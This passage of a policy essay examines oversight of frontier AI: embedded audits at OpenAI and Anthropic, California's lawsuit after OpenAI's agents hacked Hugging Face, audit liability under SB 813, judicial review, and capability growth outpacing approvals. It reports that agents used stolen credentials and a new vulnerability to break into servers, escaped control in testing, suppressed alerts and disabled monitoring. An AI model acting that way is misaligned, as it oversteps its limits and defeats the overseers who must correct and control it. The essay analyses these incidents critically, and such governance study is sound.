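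The Hugging Face investigation is therefore fairly good evidence of the misconduct it described, since people could check its account against the messages. It would be much weaker evidence that the agents had done nothing else. Despite this limit, it produced important information that the public would otherwise have had to get from OpenAI. Mother Jones comes too close to dismissing the investigation when it says the study is not exactly complete.

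### Reviewing what a company does with its models

Auditors can also assess a developer's argument that its models are safe. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with whether Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it released both its original review and an updated one, and explained how it had conducted the review and what had changed between the two versions.

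Publishing both versions is good practice. If METR had released only its updated review of the improved argument, readers might never have known that the first argument needed work. By comparing the two reviews, they could see how much Anthropic's changes had affected METR's view.

Testing only the product would miss most automated research, because that research happens inside the company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, describes a recent report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly. The report made some people in the field worry about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help. A developer can automate research for months before it releases anything, so outsiders depend on its staff, or on evaluators with access, to learn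 about it.

### The critics and the companies

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that OpenAI's assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. She wants interviews mainly because employees can point out what outsiders have overlooked. Auditors who read only an agreed list of documents will find it hard to tell whether a relevant one has been left out.

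OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff may enter the building and which employees Apollo may question. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This is likely to deter the employees who most need to talk privately, such as someone who thinks a manager has hidden a failed test.

Apollo seems to have become less happy with the arrangement. In November it called the pilot an ambitious first step, according to UA.News. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that Apollo now considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes is a small outlet, so its account needs confirmation. If it is accurate, Apollo may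 be unable to say whether OpenAI's models can secretly work against users, and the public would then learn very little from an Apollo report with no adverse findings.

Even METR's access to Anthropic has limits. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate. John Strand, who owns another security company, calls the arrangement the best news he has seen all week. Their views are compatible, since six people with good access can find important problems even if they can't vouch for the whole company.

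Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the argument doesn't depend on the magazine's motives. Reuters found experts similarly concerned that OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own reviewers.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. No law required the company to do any of this, and starting with a pilot is reasonable.

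The lack of a settled standard is a weaker excuse for secrecy than for mistakes. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Both METR and Brundage et al. had also published detailed proposals before OpenAI announced its agreements. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. OpenAI therefore knew of a fuller option and chose not to adopt it for the first phase.

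Security and trade secrets are stronger reasons to restrict access. Every additional laptop that can reach an unreleased model gives thieves another target, and an evaluator might later work for a competitor. But a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a new training method might be both a commercial secret and the reason a model learned to deceive people, in which case no contract could both fully protect the secret and fully inform the public.

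Auditors can see a company's secrets without disclosing them outside the company, and Anthropic and METR have agreed to roughly this arrangement. Anthropic keeps model architecture and customer data off limits, and METR can challenge redactions without revealing what they cover. The agreement makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that security rules out employee-like access. But it is less than two months old, and a serious leak would strengthen OpenAI's case. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing capable partners but concludes that it has not kept Altman's promise.

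### Conditions for effective assessment

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could easily overlook the most consequential ways risks arise. It could also neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. The nonprofit cites the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

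To meet the first of these concerns, auditors need to be able to investigate the causes of a risk, even when that takes them beyond the audit's original scope. If a model's tendency to deceive comes from its training, auditors who see only the finished model may detect the deception without learning why it happens or whether the next model will share it. Access to training records would help, as would the right to extend the scope during the audit. Apollo can see some of those records, but only for agreed models and periods.

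OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. These matter, but a job applicant rejected by a biased system, or a teenager encouraged to self-harm by a chatbot, needs a different kind of audit. Developers and evaluators shouldn't decide alone what to audit, because the people affected may have other priorities. A legislature could require audits of particular harms, and evaluators could ask patients, workers or parents what they most want to know.

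An assessment protects the company more than the public when the company benefits from a clean report but can hide how little the auditors saw. A court that considers an audit as evidence, as California's SB 813 allows, should also ask for a list of the auditors' requests that the developer refused. Transluce plans to publish such a list for its work at OpenAI.

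## Courts as a check on developers and regulators

The Apollo evaluators working with OpenAI can question only the employees the company authorises, whereas a court can order almost any employee with relevant knowledge to testify under oath, and can punish those who refuse. Neither the developer nor its opponent pays the judge or can replace her after an unwelcome ruling. But judges can't act until somebody sues, which usually happens only after something has gone wrong.

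A court can make a developer pay for harm, order it to change its conduct, or review a decision by a regulator or a licensed verifier.

| Purpose | Who may sue | What they must show | Where the evidence comes from | What the court can order | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | An injured person, or the family of someone who died | A careless developer or a defective product, and a link to the injury | The other side's documents and sworn testimony | Damages, sometimes with an extra sum as punishment | Often years, unless the parties settle |
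| Change of conduct | Usually a public official, sometimes a person or group that has lost money | An unlawful, deceptive or dangerous practice that may continue | Subpoenas before the suit, then documents and testimony | An injunction, penalties or repayment | Weeks or months for a temporary order, years for a final one |
| Review of a regulator | Someone whom the decision has injured | Lack of legal power, a missing procedural step or bad reasoning | Mainly the regulator's own file | Suspension or cancellation, usually so that the regulator decides again | Days or weeks for a suspension, often more than a year for a final ruling |

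### Compensation for harm

Many people now suing AI developers over injuries blame chatbots. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four suits against OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October. They had already filed a dozen in California, and the state's courts have coordinated many of these to address shared questions together.

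A plaintiff who claims negligence must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Causation is often harder to prove. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a plaintiff who says that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man later charged over bomb threats and an assault with a deadly weapon. OpenAI could argue that the man was responsible for his own actions. The plaintiff also claims that the product was defectively designed and lacked proper warnings, and seeks an injunction and punitive damages.

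The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes a case in which the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT effectively practises psychotherapy without a licence. The firm called such theories untested. If a court accepted this one, a licensing law written for human therapists would cover a chatbot without any new statute or board.

The best-known early ruling came in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

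Settlements like this get money to families sooner, but the public loses the findings that a trial would have produced. The sums can still be very large. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here’s what they passed* (2026), Meta announced a $17.1 billion settlement with several states over child safety in August, nearly three years after dozens of states first sued it over harm to young users in October 2023.

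When a compensation case does reach trial in the United States, a jury usually decides it. Tocqueville considered the jury a political institution because it gave ordinary citizens a share in governing. No audit firm or licensing board discussed so far gives members of the public that much power over an AI developer. But a verdict covers only the case being tried, and another jury may decide a similar case differently.

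Compensation works badly when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. Several nonprofits sued five frontier developers on 12 November. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites Anthropic's warning to investors two days earlier that a catastrophic AI incident might be too big for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. A developer that expects to go bankrupt in a disaster has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond what it could pay for.

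### *People v. OpenAI*

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI itself announced the incident in July. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said that its AI had used stolen credentials and found a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. The two sides agree about much of what happened but dispute whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, whether it misled people about its safeguards, and whether it broke the law.

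The California Department of Justice alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It says that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with models it knew to be dangerous, and that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The department makes these claims "based on information and belief", which means it thinks they are true but has yet to prove them.

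The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. But in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which a reader could easily take to mean 80 hacks.

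California makes two legal claims under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is unlawful if it violates some other law, such as a law against hacking. To show a fraudulent practice, the attorney general must prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that any customer lost money by believing them. If OpenAI promised constant monitoring and its own records show long gaps, a judge could decide this claim without settling any difficult question about AI.

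The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights or safety of a considerable number of people. Traditional examples include blocking a road and polluting a river. California argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI could answer that its experiments help it learn how models misbehave, and that it has since improved its safeguards. The court would have to weigh the benefits of the research against a risk that nobody can measure well.

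Courts have ruled both ways in earlier nuisance cases. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a judgment that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from older houses, but it reduced the number of houses covered. Local governments had started the case in 2000, and the companies settled it in 2019 for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids because it thought the state was stretching an old doctrine to regulate a product. A judge in San Francisco might have the same worry about AI, even though California's precedents are more favourable to the state.

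Before it sued, Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state says that OpenAI sent back little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is true, the subpoena alone got officials little more than an evaluator could have got by asking. The lawsuit gives them more power, because they can now ask a judge to rule on OpenAI's objections and to penalise the company if it still refuses.

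That evidence may not reach the public, because judges often let companies keep trade secrets confidential while the two sides exchange documents. But the judge can see the redacted material, unlike a reader of Apollo's or Transluce's report.

California wants an injunction, the return of money OpenAI gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from any misconduct, and penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents against the two named defendants, penalties could reach $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million customers who had read a misleading safety claim, they could reach $5 billion.

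The injunction probably matters more. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state's suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. "Secure" is too vague for an order that a company can be punished for disobeying, so the judge would have to specify, for example, which internet connections OpenAI must block. The judge could also appoint an outside expert to check compliance. That expert would resemble an embedded evaluator, except that OpenAI could not refuse access and the findings would go to the judge.

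OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the state appeared to be singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published shortly after the filing, reports no further step in court. No court has found that OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

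California had a financial reason not to sue OpenAI, which counts somewhat in the state's favour. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn a multibillion-dollar state deficit into a surplus. The state's attorney general is elected, so voters have some control over who brings such cases. But elections can also tempt him to pick a famous defendant, and OpenAI's complaint about being singled out deserves a better answer than the 80 incidents.

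Other states have concentrated on chatbots. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately but with the same outside lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix say the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a count about the testing of autonomous agents. Florida had sued in June, and its Attorney General's Office wants to hold Altman personally liable. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims in that suit, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. None of these state suits appears to have produced a ruling yet.

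Nine state courts could therefore consider many of the same claims at once, which would be expensive for OpenAI and might leave it with conflicting orders. But a mistake by one judge wouldn't decide the matter for the whole country.

### What an audit is worth in court

California legislators changed their minds about how far an outside assessment should protect a developer from such lawsuits. SB 813, the law that created independent verification organisations (IVOs), began in March 2025 as a safe harbour. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that a developer would have had a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage if a state-designated private body had certified its model when the harm occurred. The only exception was intentional misconduct.

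Suppose a developer could spend $4 million on better monitoring that would cut the chance of a $200 million accident by five percentage points, preventing $10 million of harm on average. Under ordinary liability, the developer would save more in expected claims than it spent. But if certification gave it a full defence and it had already been certified without the monitoring, spending the $4 million would not reduce the claims it had to pay.

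The committee's analysis similarly argued, in general terms, that immunity discourages careful planning and forces injured people to absorb losses they are not responsible for. The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation after a model it had certified caused significant harm, but this would not have helped the first victims, because the developer's defence depended on whether the model was certified when they were hurt. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, expected only a handful of organisations to qualify as certifiers and named itself as one of them.

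A later version replaced the full defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. An injured person normally has to prove carelessness in a negligence case anyway, so the presumption gave developers less protection than it may seem. Still, jurors told by a judge to presume that a company was careful might have been hard to persuade otherwise. The law Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 takes effect on 1 January and makes an audit relevant to the outcome of a case but not conclusive. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says an audit can help a company reduce its legal liability.

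| Rule | What an injured person faces | Incentive for the developer | What a certificate tells the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full defence (March 2025) | Defeat, unless the misconduct was intentional | Get certified, preferably by the least demanding certifier | Victims of a careless mistake will probably get nothing from the developer |
| Presumption of reasonable care (later version) | A jury that starts by presuming care | Get certified, and keep some evidence of care | The state trusts the certifier unless someone proves it wrong |
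| Relevant evidence (enacted) | An audit she can challenge | Get an audit that will stand up to questioning | A qualified outsider looked, and the court will ask how closely |

The enacted rule rewards good audits more than the earlier versions did. If a developer has a 50 per cent chance of losing a $100 million case, and a thorough audit would lower that to 40 per cent, the audit is worth $10 million to it. If the auditors saw only what the developer chose to show them, the audit might be worth nothing once the other side's lawyer had questioned them. Under AB 1405, auditors who check internal controls must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so injured people will have records to request.

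But a frank audit can also help a developer's opponents in court. A report that warned of weak monitoring a year before an accident would be damaging evidence, so the developer's lawyers may advise against commissioning one. They might also commission it themselves and claim that it is confidential legal advice. Capital One, a bank, made a similar claim after a data breach in 2019, but a federal court ordered it to hand over its consultant's report. A legislature that wants frank audits could require them, so that developers could not avoid bad news by choosing not to be audited.

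BSA, the software trade group, raised a different concern. It told legislators that SB 813 could create an expectation that companies need a state-designated verifier, even where other methods of accountability would work better. Lawyers for injured people will probably try to create that expectation by asking why a developer with so much money never had its model checked. A jury could still find the question fair, even though SB 813 calls audits voluntary.

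Judges have long had to decide how much it matters that a company followed industry practice. In March 1928, a gale off New Jersey sank two coal barges. The tugs towing them, including the *T.J. Hooper*, had no working radios and missed the storm warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. In 1932, the federal judge Learned Hand still ruled against the tugs' owner, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution and that "courts must in the end say what is required."

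In 1947 Hand put the idea as a formula. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

B < P × L

The $4 million monitoring system meets this test easily. Real cases are harder, because nobody can reliably estimate *P* for a new model.

*The T.J. Hooper* concerned negligence, which California does not claim in *People v. OpenAI*, but it suggests a reply to the argument that every major lab has the same problem. Following the industry is a poor excuse if the usual method has a known weakness and a better one is available at a reasonable price. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts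 to restrain them. Bonta notes that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

An auditor who certifies that a developer follows industry practice has therefore not shown that the practice is good enough. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have stopped courts from asking whether it is. Developers can fairly object that Hand's approach leaves them unsure what courts will accept, since a court may find a standard inadequate years after everyone adopted it. A public standard would help. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a 2026 version of the bill would have required a state commission to write both a minimum standard and an advanced one, but legislators removed the commission in August. For now, each court will have to work out its own benchmark.

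### Reviewing regulators and verifiers

A developer that is refused a licence will usually sue the licensing board. The judge reads the board's file rather than holding a new hearing on whether the model is safe. She asks whether the board had the legal power to refuse, followed the required procedure and gave reasons that fit the evidence. If the board failed any of these tests, she normally sends the case back for it to decide again.

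Federal judges once demanded more procedure from agencies than the law required. In the 1970s, environmental groups challenged how the Atomic Energy Commission had dealt with nuclear waste when it licensed the Vermont Yankee power plant. The commission had held a hearing but had not let opponents cross-examine its experts, and an appeals court found this inadequate. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that judges generally may not make agencies follow procedures that no law requires.

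If Congress created a federal AI board, the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling in *Vermont Yankee* would prevent a judge from requiring the board to let outside scientists question a developer's engineers merely because she thought this would produce better decisions. People who want that right have to persuade Congress to put it in the statute. The ruling protects a board from lawsuits over every procedural choice, which should help it work faster, but it also allows a board to keep poor procedures.

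Judges now defer less to agencies about what statutes mean. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves which reading is best. In that case, herring fishers objected that the statute did not clearly allow a rule making them pay up to about $710 a day for onboard observers to monitor their fishing.

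If a law required a licence before "deployment", one of the first disputes would probably be whether the word covers a model that a developer uses only internally. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and at least one of the models behind them was unreleased, so the answer could affect how much power the board would have over such an incident. Before *Loper Bright*, a court would have accepted the board's interpretation if it was reasonable. Now the judge decides what the word means, though she may find the board's expertise persuasive.

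The change has less effect on technical findings, because judges still defer to an agency's factual judgments, such as whether a safeguard works. Congress can also expressly leave a term like "adequate" for the agency to define. A well-drafted licensing law would leave the tests to the agency but state plainly which models and activities it covers. Both rulings interpret federal law, so a California court reviewing the state agency that designates IVOs would apply the state's own rules.

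The IVOs are harder to challenge. A developer that dislikes its IVO's report can complain to the agency or sue for breach of contract, but someone who relied on a careless report may have no claim. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors who had lost money on a computer company sued its auditor, and California's Supreme Court held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client. Because the case concerned financial losses, a person physically injured by a badly audited model could still argue for a wider duty. Until a court accepts that argument, the developer that pays an IVO has more recourse against it than the public does.

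The public has trouble suing regulators too. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors who objected to the agency's rules on an abortion drug could not challenge them, because the rules did not injure the doctors themselves. By the same reasoning, a developer could always challenge the denial of a license, but people who feared a newly licensed model might have to wait until it had harmed one of them. A legislature could reduce this imbalance by giving specified groups the right to take part in the board's proceedings, although federal courts would still require a real injury before hearing an appeal.

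Courts also protect developers from governments. In Anthropic's two suits over its supply chain label, a judge suspended the label and an appeals court refused to, but neither made a final decision on whether it was lawful. Judges considering temporary relief ask who is likely to win and how much harm waiting would do, and they often hesitate to interfere when the government cites national security. Even a mixed result shows that a company can challenge a military decision before judges the military does not control.

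Anthropic would have had a weaker case if it had challenged the Commerce Department's order on Claude Fable 5. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export control statute, the order's likely basis, from the ordinary rules for judicial review. Anthropic could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional or plainly outside the department's powers, but it could not have asked a judge to decide simply whether the department had good reasons, which was the main question in doubt.

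### Generalist judges and technical questions

David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, two judges on the federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed about judges' competence to review scientific questions in a 1976 case on lead in petrol. Bazelon thought that judges who did not understand the science should not pretend to, and should concentrate on making agencies hear all sides and explain their decisions. Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough to tell whether an agency's reasoning made sense, or their review would be worthless. In 1978, the Supreme Court reversed Bazelon's opinion in *Vermont Yankee*.

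There is a good case for having generalist judges decide AI cases. Judges already handle disputes about patents, surgery and aircraft crashes, with expert witnesses on both sides, and they can appoint a neutral expert if the parties' experts only confuse matters. Generalist judges are also unlikely to be hoping for a job at a frontier developer, which is harder to say of the few people who can evaluate these models. Judges who have to explain their decisions in writing to people who are not engineers produce opinions that the public can read and a higher court can correct.

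The case against courts is strongest for questions of degree. Suppose OpenAI's expert says that a testing environment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an agent escape each month, and the state's expert says 1 in 50. The judge cannot run the test herself and may believe whichever expert speaks better. In the Hugging Face investigation, three specialists had to leave much of their reading to AI agents whose analysis was often wrong. Lawyers facing the same messages will probably use similar tools, and the judge will have to evaluate those too. A judge also sees only one dispute at a time, so an order that makes sense for OpenAI's testing might stop smaller developers from testing at all if other courts copied it.

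Leventhal's view that courts should review the substance of technical decisions suits AI better, because a court that looked only at procedure would approve any decision with enough paperwork, as Michael Power's work on auditing would suggest. Judges don't need an engineer's expertise to decide whether OpenAI did the monitoring it promised or whether a board tested two rivals in the same way, since these are ordinary questions of fact. But they have no better claim than anyone else to decide how much risk the public should accept. Most American federal judges are appointed for life, so voters who disagreed with a judge's level of acceptable risk could not remove her for it.

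### Acting before the harm

The cost of litigation affects who gets this protection. Anthropic can afford to fight the Defence Department in two courts at once, but hiring a lawyer to recover a subscription would not have made sense for a customer who lost access to Fable 5. Lawyers who take injury cases for a share of the damages help people with serious injuries, and attorneys general can sue on behalf of large numbers of people with small ones. Neither helps if nobody knows about the harm. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, days after the attack began. If Hugging Face had missed it too, there might have been no lawsuit.

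In November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking an injunction before a catastrophe occurs. They are suing under the same Unfair Competition Law that California is using, but they avoid OpenAI's objection to being singled out by naming five companies. They write that "Defendants must be stopped" because the companies have no realistic plan for preventing harm from systems they don't fully understand.

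The nonprofits must first show that they have the right to sue. California's attorney general can use the law without having lost anything, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it held that an organisation can qualify if it has diverted resources to counter the practice it is suing over. The nonprofits will presumably argue that they have diverted resources in this way.

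Proving the danger will be harder. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop American support for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had overwhelmingly rejected that theory. The court dismissed the case, and in 2010 an appeals court agreed, calling the men's fear of future harm speculative. The nonprofits have much better material, because they can quote the people who run the companies they are suing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent.

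However, an executive's guess about the future of AI does not show which activity a judge should forbid. If she ordered five companies to stop developing frontier models, she would be setting national policy on her own, and many people who share the nonprofits' fears would still question her right to do it. She could more easily justify a temporary order against one kind of test, such as running hacking agents with a possible route to the internet, until the developer proved that it could contain them. Such an order would be easy to explain and fairly easy to enforce, and a higher court could lift it quickly if she was wrong.

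## How capability change outdates an approval

Licences, audit reports and injunctions are based on AI systems as they were when they were examined. If the systems then change quickly, officials and the public may keep relying on decisions about versions that no longer exist. Scholars worried about this problem long before frontier AI and disagreed about whether the law could cope with it.

### The dilemma of control

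David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify restricting it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his warning that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people build it into products, use it widely and come to depend on it. A board could easily refuse a prescribing model that no hospital had used, but it would have little evidence for its decision. After five years of use the board would have that evidence, but withdrawing the model would be harder because the hospitals might have dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

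Collingridge thought control was possible, and he advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct, to keep alternatives available, and to avoid decisions they cannot make in small steps. A board following this advice would ask both how likely a model is to fail and how quickly hospitals could stop using it. Collingridge also distrusted dominant experts. Genus and Stirling describe the "Kehoe problem", named after the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. A board that took its danger threshold from a single evaluator would risk the same mistake.

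Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions his assumptions about timing, knowledge and power. The dilemma's timing fits AI imperfectly, because evaluators can learn a good deal about a model before anyone deploys it. But an AI developer can face both halves of the dilemma at once, when nobody knows exactly what its newest model can do and millions of people already depend on its service.

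### Can the law keep up?

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) calls the law's tendency to lag behind technology the "pacing problem". In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland writes that regulations often address "a snapshot of a technology" while the technology keeps changing. Old rules then stay in force after they have stopped making sense, and new practices go unregulated.

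Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators usually make things worse by trying to catch up with new technology. He distinguishes rules, which settle in advance what people may do, from standards such as reasonable care, which leave a judge to decide once the facts are known. Negligence and fraud law consist largely of standards, so courts can apply them to a new technology without waiting for a statute. Narrow statutes, by contrast, can govern far more than their drafters intended. In 2021 the US Supreme Court rejected a reading of a 1980s anti-hacking law that, it said, would have made it a crime to embellish an online dating profile.

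Agencies have a related problem, which administrative lawyers call ossification. Dickinson explains that officials must complete so many analyses and prepare for so many lawsuits that they avoid updating their rules. Instead, they use guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are faster but harder for the public to see and challenge.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI supports Dickinson's argument, since it relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, neither of which mentions AI. But a general standard stays current only because somebody keeps applying it to new facts, and courts usually do that after the harm. Dickinson's history of needless panics over novels, comic books and radio is also a poor guide to a technology that might help someone make a biological weapon. And a finding that a particular safeguard satisfied the duty to take reasonable care could be obsolete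 within months, even though the duty itself may last for centuries.

### How much can change between examinations

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of the pace of capability change. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its researchers estimate how long an expert takes over each task, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time.

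In January METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's more demanding 80 per cent horizon, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gave roughly four months. METR's older estimate, for the years since 2019, was about seven months. Benchmark scores also suggest that progress has sped up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8.

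If a capability doubles every *d* months, then over *T* months it grows by a factor of:

2^(T/d)

| Interval | Growth if capability doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months, for a licensing decision | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months, between annual audits | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months, roughly the gap between the signing of Illinois's law and its first audit year | 23 times | 6 times |
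| 36 months, for a lawsuit | 512 times | 35 times |

An overseer that wants to keep growth between examinations below a factor of *k* must examine the technology at least every:

d × log₂(k) months

If capability doubles every four months, a board that accepts a doubling between reviews has to repeat them every four months, and a board that accepts a fourfold increase can wait eight months.

These factors describe the newest models, not a model that a board has already approved. If a developer doesn't change an approved model or its tools, the model will be no more capable a year later. The calculation therefore matters most for approvals of a whole company, such as an annual audit of its safety practices, and for standards that a board will apply to future models.

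The table illustrates the problem but doesn't predict how dangerous AI will become, because a time horizon doesn't measure risk. A model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as likely to cause a disaster, and it may be safer if its safeguards have improved. But a small gain could let a model complete the last step of an attack.

The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over a year from tenfold to 17-fold. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

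Extending the trend far enough gives absurd results. The charters in Representative Jayapal's proposal would last ten years. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would double 30 times in that period and grow about a billionfold. A 16-hour horizon would grow to cover tasks that take a person more than eight million working years. The trend would break long before then, but nobody knows when.

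### Changes to an approved system

An approval can become outdated when the developer or its customers change the system. Suppose a board licenses a model that answers doctors' questions, and a hospital later connects it to the software that sends prescriptions. The model is the same, but a mistake that a doctor would once have noticed can now reach a patient directly.

Further training can have a similar effect in small steps. If each of ten updates improves a capability by 25 per cent, together they multiply it by more than nine, though no single update looks like a new product. A law that requires fresh approval only for a "substantially new" model might never apply to any of these updates.

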